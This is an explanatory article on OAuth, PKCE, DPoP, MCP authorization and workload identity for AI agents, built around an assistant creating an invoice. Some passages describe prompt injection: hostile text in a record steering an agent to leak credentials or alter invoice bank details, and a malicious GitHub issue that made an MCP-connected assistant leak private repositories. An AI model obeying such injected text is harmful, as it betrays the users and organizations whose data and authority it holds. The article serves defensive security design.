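# Identity and delegated authorization for AI agents and machine-to-machine services

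## The parties, credentials and permissions in delegated access

Identity and delegated authorization are how one program establishes which other program is calling it, who the caller is acting for, and what the caller may do. They matter wherever programs send each other requests over a network, such as when a payroll system collects timesheets or an AI assistant works through someone's to-do list. Much of this work relies on OAuth, a family of standards that let an application get limited access to a service without the user's password.

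For example, Ana works in sales and uses an AI assistant that her employer runs. She asks it to read a customer's record and create an invoice for that customer. The record is on the employer's CRM (customer relationship management) server, and the invoice must go through a billing service that another company operates. Neither system should act on a request just because it contains Ana's name.

*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of the core standard, describes the problems that arise if Ana types her passwords into the assistant. The assistant has to store the passwords and can do everything Ana can do. She can shut it out only by changing a password, which also shuts out every other application that uses it. OAuth instead gives the assistant an access token, a credential that covers particular actions and soon expires.

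### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Ana is the user. The CRM server and the billing service are services, which are programs that answer requests from other programs. A workload is any running software that needs to authenticate to other software, so the assistant and both services are workloads.

The assistant is also an agent. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, define an agent as a workload that repeatedly interacts with a language model and a set of tools until the model or the agent's own logic ends the task. In Ana's case, the program sends the model her request and descriptions of the available tools. The model's output selects the CRM lookup, and the program makes that call and returns the customer record to the model as context. The model's next output selects the invoice function. The model selects the calls, but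 the program makes them and holds the credentials. Kasselman and colleagues rule out giving the model access to those credentials because hostile text in a customer record could manipulate it into disclosing them.

People often confuse identification, authentication and authorization. Identification is a claim about who the caller is, such as the label `sales-assistant` on a request, which anyone could have typed. Authentication is proof of that claim, such as a signature that only the holder of the assistant's private key could have made. Authorization is the decision about what an authenticated caller may do. An intern at Ana's company might authenticate at the billing service and still have no right to issue an invoice.

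Ana's task requires authenticating both her and the assistant. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, separates authenticating the agent software from authenticating the human user and capturing what the user means to delegate. The CRM server needs proof of Ana's identity to decide whose customer records to open, and proof of the assistant's identity to distinguish its requests from hers.

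### The four roles in OAuth

OAuth assigns every party to one of four roles.

| Role | Function | In Ana's task |
|---|---|---|
| Resource owner | Grants access to data or a function | Ana |
| Client | Requests access on the owner's behalf | The assistant |
| Authorization server | Authenticates the owner and the client, and issues access tokens | The employer's login server for the CRM; the billing company's login server for invoices |
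| Resource server | Holds the data or function and checks the token | The CRM server; the billing service |

Two of the names are misleading. In OAuth, the "owner" is whoever can grant access, so Ana is the owner of the customer records even though they belong to her employer in the ordinary sense. The "client" is the assistant, which may well run in a data centre rather than on a laptop. The authorization server and the resource server can be the same machine, and one authorization server can issue tokens for many resource servers.

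### The authorization code flow

When a user is present to approve access, the client uses the authorization code flow. The client must already have an identifier at the authorization server, which it can get in several ways, such as through a form filled in by a developer or an automated request. The exchange for the CRM half of Ana's task runs as follows.

1. The assistant generates a long random string, the code verifier, and stores it. From it the assistant computes the code challenge: `code_challenge = BASE64URL(SHA256(code_verifier))`.
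2. The assistant sends Ana's browser to the employer's authorization server. The request carries `response_type=code`, `client_id=sales-assistant`, a `redirect_uri`, `scope=crm.read`, a random `state`, the `code_challenge` and `code_challenge_method=S256`.
3. The authorization server looks up the client, checks the redirect URI, authenticates Ana, and asks whether the assistant may read CRM records.
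4. Ana agrees. The server sends her browser to the redirect URI with an authorization `code`, the same `state`, and `iss`, the server's own identifier.
5. The assistant compares `state` and `iss` with what it stored earlier. It then sends the code and the code verifier directly to the authorization server, bypassing the browser, and authenticates itself if it has credentials.
6. The authorization server hashes the verifier, compares the result with the challenge from step 2, and returns an access token.
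7. The assistant calls the CRM server with the token in the request's `Authorization` header.

Each of these values has a different purpose, which is easiest to see by considering what an attacker could do if it were missing.

The `client_id` identifies the registration record the authorization server should use, including the name to show Ana. It provides no protection by itself because anyone who looks at the browser's address bar can read it, and Hardt and colleagues forbid using it alone as authentication.

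The `redirect_uri` determines where the code goes. Suppose an attacker sends Ana a link that contains the assistant's real `client_id` but a redirect URI on the attacker's own site. She would see her employer's real login page and approve a familiar name, and her code would go to the attacker. To prevent this, the authorization server redirects the browser only if the URI matches the registered one character for character. Only the port number may differ, and only for an application that receives the code on the user's own machine.

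The `code` keeps the access token out of the browser, where histories and logs may expose it. A stolen code is of little use because the authorization server ties it to one client, one challenge and one redirect URI, exchanges it for a token only once, and should let it expire within ten minutes. If a second valid request arrives with the same code, two parties evidently hold it, so the server refuses the request and should revoke the tokens it has already issued for that code. A replay with a wrong verifier should not trigger this revocation. Otherwise, someone who had stolen only the code could cut off the real assistant's access.

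The `code_challenge` and its verifier make up PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal (2015) designed in *Proof Key for Code Exchange by OAuth Public Clients* to protect against the interception of codes. A thief who reads everything in Ana's browser gets the code and the challenge, but redeeming the code requires the verifier, which cannot feasibly be recovered from its SHA-256 hash. The draft recommends generating the verifier from 32 random bytes, which gives 2^256 possible values.

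PKCE also stops code injection, an attack that works even against a client that authenticates itself. The thief opens his own session with the assistant and inserts Ana's stolen code into it. Without PKCE, the assistant would redeem the code with its own valid credentials and show him Ana's customers. PKCE prevents this because the assistant must also send the verifier from the thief's session. That verifier does not match the challenge from Ana's session, so the authorization server issues no token.

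The `state` value guards against the reverse attack, a form of cross-site request forgery. An attacker obtains a code for his own account at the billing service and gets Ana's browser to deliver it to the assistant. The assistant then links Ana's session to his account, and her next invoice could go out with his bank details on it. A random `state` tied to Ana's browser session lets the assistant detect the forgery, because the attacker cannot supply the right value. PKCE also blocks the attack, because the attacker's code was issued for a different challenge. Hardt and colleagues therefore let a client rely on PKCE alone for this purpose if the client has confirmed that the authorization server supports it.

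The `iss` value matters because the assistant deals with two authorization servers. In what the draft calls a mix-up attack, the client mistakes one server's response for another's and may send a code to the wrong party. Checking `iss` lets the assistant reject any response that did not come from the server it sent Ana to.

Ana then goes through the same steps at the billing company's authorization server, this time approving a scope such as `invoices.create`. The assistant now has two access tokens, one for each service. Either authorization server may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the assistant can exchange for new access tokens without sending Ana back to the approval page. The assistant sends a refresh token only to the authorization server that issued it, never to a resource server.

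### Public and confidential clients

In step 5, the assistant authenticates itself "if it has credentials". OAuth calls a client that has credentials at the authorization server a confidential client, and one that has none a public client. The employer runs the assistant on its own machines and can keep a private key there, so the assistant can be a confidential client. If the employer shipped the assistant as a desktop program with a secret inside, every employee could extract the secret from their copy, so a program like that is normally a public client.

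A confidential client can authenticate with a shared secret, but Hardt and colleagues recommend a key pair because the authorization server then stores only the public key and has no secret that could leak. To compensate for public clients' lack of credentials, the draft requires them always to use PKCE, which confidential clients may skip under narrow conditions. The authorization server should also ask Ana again each time a public client requests access, unless it has other proof of the program's identity, because an impostor could reuse the same `client_id`.

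Refresh tokens for public clients need protection as well. The server can tie each one to a key that the client holds, or replace it at every use. With replacement, if a token is stolen, either the thief or the real client will eventually present one that is no longer valid, and the server will then cancel the whole grant. The server cannot determine which of the two sent the old token, so the real client must ask Ana for approval again.

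### Access with no user present

Some tasks run without a user present to approve access. Suppose that every night the CRM server fetches the list of paid invoices from the billing service, under a permission the two companies agreed on beforehand. The CRM server, a resource server in Ana's task, is now the client, and it uses the client credentials grant. It authenticates to the billing company's authorization server and sends `grant_type=client_credentials`, with a scope if it needs one. The authorization server replies with an access token. The exchange doesn't involve a browser, so it needs no redirect URI, `state` or authorization code.

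Only confidential clients may use this grant, because the client's credentials are the only safeguard against unauthorized access to the data. Agents can use it when they act on their own behalf, and Kasselman and colleagues want them to authenticate with short-lived credentials rather than a fixed secret. The grant is a poor fit for Ana's invoice. The assistant might obtain a token this way, but the token would identify only the assistant and give the billing service no evidence that Ana had approved anything.

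### Inside an access token

To the client an access token is an opaque string, and the client should not try to read it. The resource server has to get meaning out of it, either by asking the authorization server (a procedure called introspection) or by reading signed contents. A common format for signed contents is the JSON Web Token, or JWT. Bertocci (2021), in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, sets out a standard layout, and in that layout the assistant's token for the CRM server might decode to this:

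```
Header
{ "typ": "at+jwt", "alg": "RS256", "kid": "key-3" }

Claims
{
  "iss": "login.employer.example",
  "sub": "ana-5521",
  "client_id": "sales-assistant",
  "aud": "crm.employer.example",
  "scope": "crm.read",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796465700,
  "jti": "f81c07"
}
```

`iss` names the authorization server that issued the token. `sub`, the subject, is Ana, and `client_id` is the assistant, so the CRM server can record both the person and the program acting for her. `aud`, the audience, is the one service that should accept the token; the client can name it in its request with a `resource` parameter. In practice, `iss` and `aud` would usually be full https addresses. `scope` lists the permissions. `iat` and `exp` give the times of issue and expiry in seconds since the start of 1970, and this token is valid for 15 minutes. `jti` is the token's serial number. The token ends with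 a signature over everything before it.

The CRM server first confirms that `typ` marks an access token, because login systems also issue other JWTs that look similar. It checks that `iss` exactly matches the authorization server it trusts and that `aud` contains its own identifier. It verifies the signature with that authorization server's published keys and rejects any token whose `alg` is `none`, meaning unsigned. The current time must be earlier than `exp`, with an allowance of a few minutes for differences between clocks. If any check fails, the CRM server returns an `invalid_token` error.

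A server can still refuse a request that carries a valid token. If the assistant tried to delete the record, the CRM server would return `insufficient_scope` because the token's scope includes only `crm.read`. The CRM server can also apply its own rules, such as limiting Ana to customers in her region. If the assistant sent this token to the billing service by mistake, that service would reject it on the audience check alone.

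Under the client credentials grant, no user takes part, so the subject field (`sub`) identifies the client. Bertocci warns that a resource server could then mistake a client for a user. For example, if an authorization server copied `client_id` into `sub` and let clients choose their own identifiers, a malicious client could register as `ana-5521`, and a careless resource server would take it for Ana.

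### Bearer tokens and proof of possession

All of those checks test the token without verifying who sent it. A token that works for anyone who holds it is called a bearer token. If the assistant's token leaks through a log file, anyone who finds it can read CRM records until it expires.

Proof of possession closes that gap by tying the token to a private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) specifies one way to do this. The assistant generates a key pair and signs a small proof when it requests the token. The authorization server puts a hash of the public key in the token's `cnf` field. The assistant then attaches a new signed proof to every request, covering the HTTP method, the target address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The CRM server checks the signature and confirms that the public key matches the hash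 in the token. Someone who has copied only the token cannot produce a valid proof.

DPoP does not help against an attacker who runs code inside the assistant, since that code can use the key too. The proofs also don't cover the body of a request, so the integrity of the invoice amount still depends on the encrypted connection. The resource server must support DPoP as well, because one that supports only bearer tokens will most likely ignore the `cnf` field and accept a stolen token. DPoP is separate from client authentication, and public clients are among its main users. It shows that the sender holds the key the token was issued to, but not what program the sender is.

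### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose software kits had passed 400 million monthly downloads by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The host is the application the user interacts with, which here is the assistant. An MCP client is a connector inside the host, and an MCP server offers data to read and tools to call, such as a customer lookup. A server may run on the same machine as the host and take its credentials from the local environment. A remote server can be reached over the network by unknown callers, and without authorization it would have to serve all of them or none. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional but specifies an OAuth-based procedure for servers reached over HTTP. Dissanayaka's *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (2026)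 maps these parts to OAuth's roles. The MCP client is the OAuth client, the MCP server is the resource server, and the authorization server may be a separate system. If Ana's CRM server is a remote MCP server, the assistant's first request carries no token and gets a 401 ("unauthorized") response that points to a document listing the authorization servers the CRM trusts. The assistant picks one, identifies itself there, and sends Ana's browser to the approval page.

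## Why arrangements for fixed clients fail for agents

An authorization server needs either an existing record of the assistant or a way to create one. In most OAuth deployments, a developer creates this record long before the client first connects. In a 2026 essay, McGuinness calls this a closed world, in which developers configure clients, authorization servers and resource servers to recognize each other before any of them runs. This made OAuth's security easier to analyse, because the clients that could connect to an authorization server were known in advance. The arrangement rests on seven assumptions, and an agent can break all of them in a single task.

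### Registration before first contact

According to Hardt and colleagues, a developer typically creates an account on the authorization server's website, accepts the terms and registers the client there. Parecki (2025) notes that this works well when there is one central server, such as Google's. But MCP users often connect to a server by pasting its address into the client, so the client's developer may never have heard of that server.

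Suppose Ana's invoice has to go through a billing company that the assistant has never dealt with. The company's authorization server doesn't recognise `sales-assistant` and has no redirect URI registered for it, so the server can't send an error back without risking a redirect to an attacker's site. Ana sees an error page, and the assistant's operator sees an authorization request that never got a reply.

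Registering every client everywhere would prevent this, but the numbers grow quickly. With 500 client applications and 2,000 servers, each with its own authorization server, the number of pairs is:

`500 × 2,000 = 1,000,000`

At ten minutes per form, a million registrations would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work for one person. Each additional client adds 2,000 registrations, and each additional server adds 500. The million is an upper limit, since many clients and servers will never connect, and a client can use one registration for all servers that share an authorization server. If the 2,000 servers relied on only 50 authorization servers, the 500 clients would need 25,000 registrations.

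Automating registration saves people from filling in forms, but it still creates records and can multiply them. In August 2025 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol reported that each installed copy of an application typically gets its own identifier, so an administrator may see hundreds or thousands of records for one program. Under the July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), clients should use pre-registered details if they have them, otherwise try two automated methods, and ask the user to type in the details only if neither works.

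### Servers chosen at run time

A developer building a conventional integration reads the service's documentation and writes the authorization server's address and the necessary scopes into the program. Ana's assistant may not learn of the billing service until the model selects it from a catalogue of tools. The service's 401 response can point to a metadata document with the missing details, but McGuinness identifies two faults in that process.

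The resource identifier in the document must exactly match the URL the assistant requested, so one document can't cover a billing API's separate paths for invoices and customers. The authorization server may also ignore the resource the assistant named and issue a token for a different one. The billing service then returns a 403 ("forbidden") error, and neither the assistant nor its operator can tell why. One draft would fix the first fault by allowing a matching path prefix, and another would fix the second by having the authorization server name the resource in its reply.

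The problem of trust is harder to fix. A malicious tool server could direct the assistant to an authorization server that an attacker controls, and a valid HTTPS certificate would show only who controls the domain. The billing service also can verify the signature on a token from an unknown issuer and still have no basis for trusting that issuer.

### Permissions fixed in advance and a user who is present

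Each authorization server defines its own scopes, and a developer normally decides which ones to request when writing the client, but an agent's needs emerge as it works. The assistant might find that the customer's tax number is missing and try to add it to the CRM record, which `crm.read` doesn't allow. The operator sees `insufficient_scope` errors in the middle of tasks and may be tempted to give the assistant every scope it could need.

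*Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns against such broad, long-lived tokens. This working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, compares eleven uses of agents with what OAuth can do. An existing extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a client request permission to pay $50 to a named recipient instead of requesting a general payment scope. But the request has to specify the amount and the recipient, which an agent may have only after several other steps.

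The authorization code flow also requires the user to be at a browser, with the task fresh in mind. In one of the draft's examples, Alice asks her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic. On Tuesday afternoon she receives a request for `parks.book` and `calendar.write` that doesn't mention the picnic, the park or the fee. She can't easily tell it from phishing, and she can only grant or deny it. For an operator, this means that tasks stall until someone answers and users approve requests without reading them.

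More prompts would make this worse. South describes an agent that receives one instruction to reallocate an advertising budget and makes hundreds of API calls within seconds. Nobody could review those calls one at a time. If the agent controls a browser, a click on "Approve" is weak evidence of the user's consent, since the agent could have clicked it.

### Authority that travels one hop

An ordinary access token names one user and one client. Suppose the assistant hands Ana's invoice to a specialist invoicing agent. If it also hands over its own token, the billing service's log will name the assistant, although the invoicing agent made the call. If the invoicing agent instead gets a token in its own name, the log may not mention Ana.

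In their draft, Chen and colleagues describe an insurance claim that passes through four agents, for intake, verification, adjudication and payment. The bank at the end needs to verify the whole path back to the customer. Token exchange, an OAuth procedure for trading one token for another, can record who is acting for whom, but Chen and colleagues identify no standard way to make a longer chain verifiable.

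Splitting a task between agents can also let them exceed the user's spending limit. A user might allow a total of 100 units for a business trip, with a flight agent and a hotel agent working in separately run systems. If each agent holds a valid authorization for up to 100, together they can spend 200. Neither system would report an error, and the overspend would appear only on the bill.

### Behavior that the code does not determine

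When a company registers a conventional program, a reviewer can read the code to confirm that it creates an invoice only after a user presses a button, which OAuth itself doesn't check.

Any text that an agent's model reads can influence its next call. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a proposal that traces the problem to the design of language models, which process tool definitions and user instructions as the same kind of input despite their different security implications. A note in a customer record could therefore cause the assistant to put a stranger's bank details on Ana's invoice. The assistant would be a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority. The operator would see an authenticated client, a valid token and a permitted action.

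*Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* (Kalyanasundaram, 2026) describes such an attack, which researchers demonstrated in May 2025. They posted a malicious issue on the code-hosting site GitHub. An AI assistant connected through MCP read it and leaked data from the user's private repositories.

### Clients that last and can keep a secret

A registration record and a private key suit a program that runs for years on the same machines. Ana's employer might start a fresh copy of the assistant for each request, or run a thousand copies at once. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that anyone with access to a container image, a model or an API key can duplicate it, and that the copies are cryptographically identical.

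If all copies of an agent share one key, the operator can't tell which copy made a bad call, or cut that copy off without stopping the rest. Giving each copy its own key solves this but adds work. A token bound to one copy's key is useless to another, so each new sub-agent needs its own token from the authorization server.

Copies that share a refresh token can fail more confusingly. If the authorization server replaces the token at every use, a second copy may present the old one. The server then treats the token as stolen and cuts off every copy, even though no theft occurred.

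### Strains that agents inherited

Several of these assumptions were already in trouble before agents became common.

| Assumption | Earlier strain | Earlier response |
|---|---|---|
| Registration comes first | Self-hosted services, too numerous for each app developer to register with | Dynamic client registration |
| The client knows its servers | Self-hosted services at addresses the developer can't predict | Published authorization server metadata |
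| Permissions are fixed | Payments that need approval for a specific amount and recipient | Rich Authorization Requests |
| A person is present | Scheduled jobs, and devices without a browser | Client credentials; approval on a second device |
| Authority travels one hop | Microservices that call each other to answer one request | Token exchange; transaction tokens |
| Behavior is predictable | Bugs and break-ins | Code review and patches |
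| The client lasts and keeps a secret | Mobile apps with extractable secrets; short-lived microservices | Public clients with PKCE; short-lived workload credentials |

Registration is the clearest example of an arrangement for fixed clients that fails for agents. Several OAuth applications had built their own automated registration before the IETF's *RFC 7591* (2015) standardised it. Mobile apps had also forced OAuth to support clients that can't keep a secret confidential.

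Agents add decisions at run time. A microservice may pass a request through five others, but engineers chose those five and usually work for the company that runs them. Ana's assistant can choose a service, an action and a helper agent after deployment, based on text that an outsider may have written. It can make these choices hours after Ana last looked at a screen. Earlier responses dealt least well with the assumption of predictable behavior, because reviewing code does little to predict what a model will select when it reads a new document.

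### Three common makeshifts

Operators who run into these problems often reuse existing credentials. The quickest option is to let the agent use the user's own session. If the assistant acts inside Ana's login, the billing service's log doesn't show which actions were hers and which were the assistant's. The assistant also has all her permissions, however small the task, and cutting it off usually means ending her session too. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent uses Charlie's subscription to download hundreds of research papers. The database service treats the traffic as an attack or data scraping and locks the account, which shuts out Charlie too.

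A shared service account separates the software from the person, but the log shows only an account such as `sales-bot`, not which employee gave the instruction or which agent carried it out. The account needs enough access for everyone who uses it, so an intern could ask the agent for an invoice that the billing service would not let him create directly. The shared account still works after Ana leaves the company and her own account is removed, and disabling it stops every agent that depends on it. Kalyanasundaram adds that such accounts usually have no owner or expiry date, so there may be nobody to ask whether one is still in use.

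A static API key is often the only option when a service has no authorization server. Chen and colleagues describe Dana, who copies a key into her agent's settings so the agent can file notes in such a service. The key works until someone deletes it, it gives access to everything in the account, and Dana can't see it after setup. Anyone who copies the key can use it, so the log records the key but not the caller. Deleting the key stops access but also breaks every other program that uses it, and Dana may not remember which programs those are.

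Sessions make actions the hardest to attribute, and API keys are usually the hardest to limit. Service accounts are the easiest to fix, because an operator can give each agent its own account with an owner, narrow permissions and short-lived credentials. Few organizations seem to have done this. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 21.9% treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

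### The case for treating an agent as an ordinary client

All three workarounds bypass existing standards, and some specialists conclude that this causes most of the trouble. South treats an agent calling an outside service as a client application, to which years of OAuth practice apply. If Ana's assistant has its own registration, the billing service can log both of them, and an administrator can disable the assistant without locking Ana out.

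Kalyanasundaram favours extending existing standards and treats new protocols as a last resort. He argues that tokens with narrower permissions would have limited the harm from the GitHub attack even though the malicious instructions reached the model. This is plausible, since an assistant with access only to the public repository would have had no private data to leak.

Microsoft argued in 2025 that agents should register as agents rather than as clients and have their own permissions. It also accepted that OAuth works well for today's task-focused agents that act for a user. Adding a field to the registration record to mark a client as an agent would meet part of Microsoft's request without adding a fifth role to OAuth. *AIP* (2026) proposes a new identity protocol for agents but still recommends OAuth when people authenticate to services within a single domain.

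Some of the gaps in the IETF draft are also narrower than they appear. Chen and colleagues describe OAuth as collecting all permissions at the start, but a client can send the user back to approve another scope later if the user is available. One of their eleven cases involves an agent that deletes files on a laptop, and they acknowledge that OAuth was never meant to control local files.

The ordinary-client view fits Ana's CRM lookup well, because her employer runs the assistant, the login server and the data. It is less convincing for the invoice, because an unfamiliar billing company can't use her employer's good practice to decide whether to trust the assistant. In both parts of the task, a correctly registered agent can still misuse a permission it properly holds.

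### The OpenID Foundation's diagnosis and later surveys

The OpenID Foundation's October 2025 whitepaper divides the problem in much the same way. South concludes that existing OAuth methods work for agents that operate while the user waits and stay within a single trust domain (a set of systems under one identity authority). These methods may be inadequate when an agent crosses domains, acts with high autonomy, continues long after the request or serves several people at once.

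In the paper's example of long-running work, an agent spends days or weeks setting up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits, far longer than a token tied to someone's login session should last. In its example of shared use, a chief financial officer's agent answers questions in a group chat. The agent can read salary data because the officer can, and it may then post that data to colleagues who aren't allowed to see it. No widely used protocol restricts the agent to what everyone in the chat may see.

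South also warns that agents operating a browser bypass the controls on APIs, because their clicks look like a person's to the website. Another concern is that each identity vendor will build its own incompatible system for agents.

Chen and colleagues added more detail in 2026, particularly on revocation. OAuth's standard revocation request cancels one token at a time, so a security team dealing with a compromised laptop might have to send thousands of requests during an attack. No standard command withdraws everything that belongs to one task. The draft also separates permission to act from evidence of approval. A token with `invoices.create` shows that the assistant was allowed to create invoices, but not that Ana approved this invoice for this amount.

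Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and were more pessimistic. They list five gaps: verifying what an agent intends, assigning responsibility along chains of delegation, protecting the integrity of an agent's identity, enforcing governance that outsiders can inspect, and sustaining all of this in operation. In their view, agent identity needs a design from first principles, partly because a credential can show what an agent is but can't guarantee what it will do. The same is true of an employee's badge, however, and employers respond by limiting which doors it opens and recording its use. The argument therefore supports tighter permissions and better records more strongly than a new design. Among current proposals, the AIMS draft combines existing standards, while AAuth redesigns authorization around first contact.

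There is still little research on delegation. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey of security work on coding agents, counted only two papers on identity and credential delegation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a November 2026 survey, covers newer mechanisms that track an agent's spending during a session or revoke individual links in a delegation chain. These mechanisms depend on coordinated, up-to-date records. To enforce the 100-unit travel budget, for example, the airline's system would need a current record of what the hotel agent had already spent.

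## Giving an agent or service a verifiable identity

An operator that wants to stop running agents on shared keys must first decide what each identity names. `sales-assistant` could mean the product, one version of it, or a single running copy. *Workload Identifier* (Rosomakho and Salowey, 2026) specifies an address-like format that can express any of these. Each identifier starts with a trust domain, normally a domain name the operator owns, followed by a path that can be as specific as the operator likes.

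| What the identifier names | Example | What an auditor can see | What an administrator can cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | `spiffe://employer.example` (the start of every identifier below) | Which organization ran the software | Everything the organization runs |
| Product | `.../sales-assistant` | Which program made the call | All copies of the assistant |
| Version | `.../sales-assistant/sha256/c4db...` | Which build made the call | One faulty build |
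| Running instance | `.../sales-assistant/iid-1f81...` | Which copy made the call | One copy |

A more detailed identifier helps the auditor but makes access rules harder to maintain. If it includes a hash of the code, the identifier changes with every update, and so must the CRM server's rules. If it names the instance, administrators can't list the identifiers in advance. The CRM server could accept any identifier that begins with `.../sales-assistant/`, but Rosomakho and Salowey advise against matching on prefixes unless a policy explicitly allows it.

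A practical compromise is to use one name for the product and give each copy its own key and numbered credentials. This keeps the access rules short, and an auditor can trace a call to one copy if the services log the credential's number and the issuer records which copy received it.

An agent's identity should also reflect its configuration. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, the configured agent and the running workload. A sales assistant and a human resources assistant may share the same code and model but have different tools and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives the model). A hash of the code would not distinguish them, so they need separate identifiers. The employer also shouldn't give a retired assistant's identifier to a new one. Access rules written for the old assistant would admit the new one, and an auditor could attribute the new assistant's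 calls to the old one.

### Issuing a credential with SPIFFE

To prove its identity, a workload needs a credential that ties its identifier to a key it controls. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of open specifications for issuing such credentials automatically. *WIMSE Architecture* (Salowey, 2026) describes a procedure that follows SPIFFE's design, with a central identity server and a helper program on each host. SPIFFE calls the helper an "agent", although it has no language model. The procedure might run as follows for Ana's assistant.

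1. An administrator at Ana's employer writes a rule: a program that runs from the approved container image, under the `sales` service account, on a production machine, gets the identifier `spiffe://employer.example/sales-assistant`.
2. The host proves what it is to the identity server, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed or with a key in a security chip.
3. The assistant starts and asks the helper for an identity over a local connection. The helper asks the operating system and the container platform what is at the other end of that connection.
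4. The assistant or the helper generates a key pair. The helper sends the public key and the evidence to the identity server.
5. The server compares the evidence with the rule. If they match, it signs a certificate or token that binds the identifier to the public key.
6. Before the credential expires, the helper requests a new one, usually with a new key. The server can check the evidence again and refuse if, for example, the container image has changed.

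Attestation means checking evidence about a workload and its host. A program can keep its API keys in a password vault, but it then needs a credential to open the vault, and someone has to store that credential somewhere. Attestation avoids this problem because the platform can observe what the assistant is, so the assistant needs no secret to start with. Container platforms have offered a simpler version for years. *Best Current Practice for Workload Identity* (Hofmann and Tschofenig, 2024) describes how Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, places signed tokens inside workloads, which can use them as OAuth client credentials.

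The employer now has to trust the platform. An intruder with full control of a host can probably obtain any identity the identity server would issue to programs on that host. An intruder who steals the server's signing key can create credentials for the whole trust domain until every service stops trusting that key.

### What WIMSE adds

WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) is an IETF working group that is standardizing how OAuth, JWTs and SPIFFE fit together. Two of its credentials matter here. Campbell, Salowey and colleagues (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Credentials*, define a Workload Identity Certificate for use in encrypted connections and a Workload Identity Token for use inside individual requests. The assistant's token might decode to this:

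```
Header
{ "typ": "wit+jwt", "alg": "ES256", "kid": "id-7" }

Claims
{
  "iss": "https://identity.employer.example",
  "sub": "spiffe://employer.example/sales-assistant",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796468400,
  "jti": "w-20c9",
  "cnf": { "jwk": { "kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256",
                    "alg": "ES256", "x": "...", "y": "..." } }
}
```

The subject is the assistant, not Ana, because this token identifies software and grants no access. The token lasts one hour. Its `cnf` field contains the assistant's public key, and the assistant must prove that it holds the matching private key whenever it presents the token. SPIFFE's older JWT format has no such requirement, so its tokens are bearer tokens.

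A service that receives the token must already know which keys to trust for `employer.example`. Campbell and colleagues forbid using the token to find those keys, for example by following the address in `iss`. Otherwise, an attacker could run an identity server, sign a token that names the sales assistant, and point the CRM server to the attacker's keys. A valid signature proves only that the sender belongs to the trust domain. The CRM server still has to compare the full identifier with the one it expects, or another agent in the same domain, such as the employer's lunch-menu bot, could pass for the sales assistant.

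The certificate is compatible with SPIFFE's existing format and already in wide use. The token is much newer. In October 2026, SPIFFE's implementation of it was in beta, and the security companies Defakto and Teleport described theirs as alpha and research. The working group had planned to submit a token standard by March 2025, according to its charter in IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*.

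### Proving the identity on a request

In TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, normally only the server proves its identity. With mutual TLS, the assistant does too, by presenting its certificate and signing part of the opening exchange with its private key. Every request on that connection then comes from an authenticated sender, and the application doesn't have to sign anything.

This stops working when a proxy terminates the TLS connection. Many companies put a gateway or load balancer in front of their services to inspect and route traffic. The assistant authenticates to the gateway, which opens a separate connection to the CRM server, so the CRM server can authenticate only the gateway. The gateway could add a header that names the assistant, but the CRM server would have to trust the gateway to set it correctly and to remove any copy forged by a caller.

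Signing each request avoids this problem because the signature passes through the gateway. A Workload Proof Token is a small signed JWT that accompanies the identity token. In the format that Campbell and Schwenkschuster (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Proof Token*, specify, the assistant's proof for one CRM request might contain:

```
{
  "aud": "https://crm.employer.example/customers/412",
  "exp": 1796464860,
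  "jti": "p-7d31",
  "wth": "<hash of the identity token>"
}
```

The CRM server checks the signature against the public key in the identity token, and checks that `wth` matches that token and that `aud` refers to the server itself. It must take its own address from its configuration, not from the request's `Host` header, which an attacker could falsify. It should also store each `jti` until the proof expires so that nobody can reuse the proof. This is difficult when the CRM runs on several machines, because an attacker might send a copied proof to a machine that has not received the original.

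The proof token does not cover the body of the request, so a malicious gateway could change the amount on an invoice. HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard for signing chosen parts of a web request, can prevent this. The WIMSE profile that Kasselman and colleagues describe requires the sender to sign the method, the path and query, a hash of the body, and the identity token. But a harmless proxy can break the signature by rewriting a path.

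| Method | What the destination can verify behind a proxy | Protects the body from the proxy | Identifies the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | The proxy's identity | No | Yes, on a direct connection |
| Workload Proof Token | The original caller | No | Yes |
| HTTP Message Signatures with an identity token | The original caller | Yes, if the signature covers a hash of the body | Yes |
| DPoP | That the sender holds the key bound to the access token | No | No |

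DPoP resembles the proof token, but the assistant can generate its own DPoP key without an identity server vouching for the software, so the proof doesn't identify the program. Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the IETF's OAuth group met in September 2026 to discuss a proposal to bind access tokens to keys with HTTP Message Signatures instead of DPoP.

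Companies can't combine these methods freely. Since August 2026, the proof token has gone in the request's `Authorization` header. An OAuth access token goes there too, and a request may have only one such header. Campbell and Schwenkschuster intend this restriction, because accepting a bearer token alongside the proof would reduce the request's security to that of the bearer token. Ana's customer lookup needs an access token, so DPoP or an HTTP signature suits it better. The proof token suits calls between the CRM server's internal services, where information about Ana can travel in a separate header.

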